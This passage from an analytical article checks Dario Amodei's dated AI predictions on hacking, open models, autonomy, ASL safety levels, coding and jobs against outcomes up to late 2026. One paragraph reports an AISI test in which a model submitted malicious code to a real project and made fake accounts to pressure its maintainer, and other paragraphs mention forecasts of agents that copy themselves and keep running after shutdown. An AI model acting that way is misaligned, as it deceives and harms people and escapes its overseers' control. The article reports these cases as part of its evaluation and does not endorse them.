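The "on a grand scale" part of Amodei's claim is harder to judge. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). It added that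 the methods were familiar and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. Amodei was right about the ability and about serious misuse within his window, but the broad increase in attacks became visible a couple of months after it closed.

### Models that anyone can download

At the hearing, Amodei said the openly released models of 2023 posed relatively limited risks but that their growth was "going down a very dangerous path". According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he had no objection to small and medium-sized open models but worried about larger ones because a company can't take them back once they are released.

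Amodei attached no separate date to this claim, though he mentioned the two to three years for biology in the same answer. By June 2026, Uren thought that the Five Eyes agencies no longer believed they could keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands, and that progress in downloadable models had made the argument over access to Mythos pointless. Amodei was right about the direction for hacking, but his claim can't be scored on speed because he gave no date.

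### Autonomous AI

Amodei expected the risks from "truly autonomous models" to come later than those from biology, but he was vague about how much later. He told Senator Blumenthal that it "might not be a whole, whole lot more" than two to three years. He told Senator Hawley "maybe not much longer", and near the end of the hearing he put models that copy themselves "some unspecified period after" the biological risks. By all three statements, the risks would arrive around July 2026 at the earliest, and he gave no latest date.

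He was more specific in April 2024, when he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that models close to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild" could arrive between 2025 and 2028. This Week Health gave only the earliest year of that range in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able...*, much as newspapers had shortened his biological forecast to two years.

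In one sense, autonomous AI has arrived. When senators asked in 2023 about AutoGPT, software that made chatbots take actions on the internet, Amodei said it was "not particularly effective" yet. By 2026 AI agents were doing long pieces of work alone. Outlook Business cites METR's finding that the length of task they can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, or about eightfold a year.

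In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI described a test from that July in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access and no hacking safeguards, and AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

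That is the sort of behaviour Amodei feared from models acting by themselves, but it is far short of a model surviving in the wild. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, predicts that in 2027 a deployed agent will copy itself and keep running after the original is shut down. Amodei's range ends in two years.

His colleagues now worry more about AI that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the company warned in June 2026 that AI might soon be able to advance without human involvement. The Council on Foreign Relations says Anthropic places the breakthrough perhaps two years away. Co-founder Jack Clark told Axios in May that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. His prediction has a probability, a deadline and a fairly clear event, so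 it will be much easier to score than anything in the 2023 testimony.

### ASL-3 and ASL-4

Amodei also predicted when models would reach Anthropic's own safety levels. He told Klein he thought ASL-3 could easily come in 2024 or 2025. In November 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that he "would not be surprised at all" if it came in 2025. He thought it could still come in 2024, and he would be "very, very surprised" if it took until 2030.

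In March 2025, Dario Amodei said of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) that "we may actually hit that this year" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Ten weeks later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

This prediction was accurate about what Anthropic would do, but Amodei runs the company and knew how far its preparations had advanced. He told Fridman that the safeguards would be ready "quite soon". It is still unproven as a prediction about models, because in both interviews he defined ASL-3 by what a model could do. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that an unskilled person could follow such a model's instructions and do what then took something like a doctorate in virology. Without safeguards, he said, the number of people able to do highly destructive things would rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of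 millions. No published experiment comes close to establishing this roughly thousandfold increase.

Amodei gave Klein a range of 2025 to 2028 for ASL-4 before Anthropic had defined the level. He told Fridman that the company doesn't specify ASL-4 until it has reached ASL-3. When he spoke to Klein, the sign of dangerous autonomy was a model that could nearly survive by itself. Seven months later, after Anthropic had revised its policy, the sign was "some amount of acceleration in AI research".

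Whether Amodei was right depends on which of his descriptions one uses. No model is known to have met the description he gave Klein. The one he gave Fridman is so loose that Anthropic's models may have met it by early 2026, when Amodei estimated that they were speeding up work by 15% to 20%. On misuse, he told Fridman that an ASL-4 model could make an already knowledgeable state more capable. Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers comes close to that.

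In February 2026, Anthropic overhauled the policy the prediction depended on. It dropped the policy's central promise, which was never to train a model unless the company could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate (Fortune, 2026). Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic had not announced an ASL-4 model by then, and its later assessments use other thresholds. The predicted range runs until 2028, but the prediction can no longer be scored cleanly.

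### Eighteen months for governments

Anthropic's October 2024 post also said that governments should act on AI "in the next eighteen months" because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". That period ended in April 2026. This was advice, but it implied a forecast that waiting longer would be dangerous.

The timing of the hacking prediction was very good, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the last month of the period. Governments had done only part of what Anthropic wanted. California and New York had passed laws on large developers, but Congress had not required companies to test their models, and Amodei was still asking for such a law in June. Insurance Journal reports that in early May, just after the deadline, the White House was weighing rules on the release of new models.

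Anthropic had also warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order was abrupt and came with no published reasoning, so it looks much like what the post described, though Anthropic, as the target, is not a neutral judge of it.

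### Chatbots, programmers and jobs

We can use Amodei's more general predictions to check how well he judged the pace of AI progress, without the complications of weapons and safeguards. In his August 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he discussed a model that would seem "like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. "I think that could happen in two or three years," he said, or between August 2025 and August 2026.

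When the two men met again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel told Amodei, "You were right." But Patel was dissatisfied, because he had expected a system that could pass this test to automate large parts of office work, and it hadn't. Amodei had said in 2023 that models might reach this level before they seriously changed the economy, because companies take time to work out how to use a new tool.

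His predictions about programming were less accurate. On 10 March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

Amodei later told Patel that the 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He had not originally limited it to some places, and the evidence is doubtful even for Anthropic. Outlook Business reports that as of May 2026, eight months after the later date, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its own software. Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had passed 90%. Merged code leaves out temporary scripts and discarded attempts, however, so AI might have written 90% of all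 the lines by then.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, took the episode as some evidence that Amodei makes "overly aggressive" predictions. Its author was more worried that Amodei would not admit to being wrong. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was less critical, concluding that he "wasn't exactly right" but had erred mainly by oversimplifying. Its author had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it.

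Both judgments are fair. Few people in early 2025 expected AI to be writing most of a leading company's code a year later, and he was nearly right that it would. But he gave a deadline in months, missed it, and then defended the claim by narrowing it.

He also complained to Patel that people had misunderstood him as saying that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. The complaint is fair, because he had said at the original event that programmers would still decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive for a while.

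His prediction about jobs is bolder. Fortune (2026) reports that in a January 2026 essay he forecast the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He had made the same prediction in May 2025, so repeating it moved the window eight months later, to between January 2027 and January 2031. Far fewer than half of those jobs had disappeared by December 2026, but neither prediction's deadline has passed.

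The most ambitious claim is also still unresolved. In March 2025 Amodei was 70% or 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two to four years. In February 2026 he told Patel he expected them in one to three years. Both ranges run from early 2027 to early 2029, so he had not moved the date, though he now called it "more like a 50/50 thing".

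Anthropic officially forecast an earlier date, late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, using its own definition of such systems, estimated a chance of around 6% that they would exist by early 2027.

### Early or late?

| Claim | Made | Window | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: misuse "on a grand scale" | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | AI-led spying in 2025, Mythos Preview in April 2026, a wider rise in attacks from September | Ability on time, scale slightly late |
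| Open models: "a very dangerous path" | July 2023 | None given | Governments warn that hacking tools are spreading | Right direction, no date to score |
| "Truly autonomous" AI | July 2023 | Soon after July 2026 | Agents do long tasks alone, but none is known to survive by itself | Open |
| Like a "well educated human" for an hour | August 2023 | August 2025 to August 2026 | Patel conceded it in February 2026 | True |
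| ASL-4 | April 2024 | 2025 to 2028 | Anthropic changed its policy | No clean score possible |
| Governments must act | October 2024 | To April 2026 | State laws, but no federal testing law | Deadline well timed for hacking |
| ASL-3 | November 2024 | Probably 2025 | Applied in May 2025 as a precaution | Right about the safeguards, unproven about the models |
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | More than 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too soon |
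| AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | The same | Too soon |
| Nobel-level models | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Not yet due | Open |
| Half of entry-level office jobs gone | January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2031 | Not yet due | Open |

In both of his clear misses, Amodei predicted that something would happen sooner than it did. Nothing on the list arrived well before he expected it. Other forecasters have tended to expect slower progress than occurred, as AISI did with the growth of hacking ability and the biosecurity experts did with the virology test.

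Two misses are weak evidence of a bias, especially since he made both predictions together and about the same subject. They also had by far the shortest deadlines, and a three-month window leaves much less room for error than a year-wide one like the window for hacking. For comparison, the State of AI Report graded ten of its own predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

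Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin seems reasonable for describing how models went from the level of a clever schoolchild to that of a professional, but it is very large for a dated warning. Anthropic's 2023 forecast was two to three years, which it explicitly contrasted with "five or more". Give or take two years, that forecast covers everything from immediately to five years.

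It is also too early to tell whether he is well calibrated. The claims that can now be checked used words such as "could" and "may", and those with probabilities, such as the 70% or 80% for Nobel-level models, are not yet due.

He has predicted what models can do more accurately than he has predicted their effects. He says this is because new technology takes time to spread. A large company has to get legal approval, pass security checks and persuade its managers before thousands of programmers can use a tool that a start-up adopts in an afternoon. Patel suspects this is an excuse. He argues that an AI model should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read a company's entire records in minutes, so slow adoption suggests that the models still lack something.

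The code figures partly support Patel. Anthropic makes Claude and has strong reasons to use it, so legal approval and reluctant managers are unlikely to explain a missed date there. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of AI's effects. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter in the spring of 2026 as they had before 2025, yet in February Amodei estimated the overall speed-up at only 15% to 20%. Patel also cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done.

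Hacking is the exception, with consequences following the ability within months. A hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection, faces none of the reviews that Amodei described, and can retry a failed attempt within minutes.
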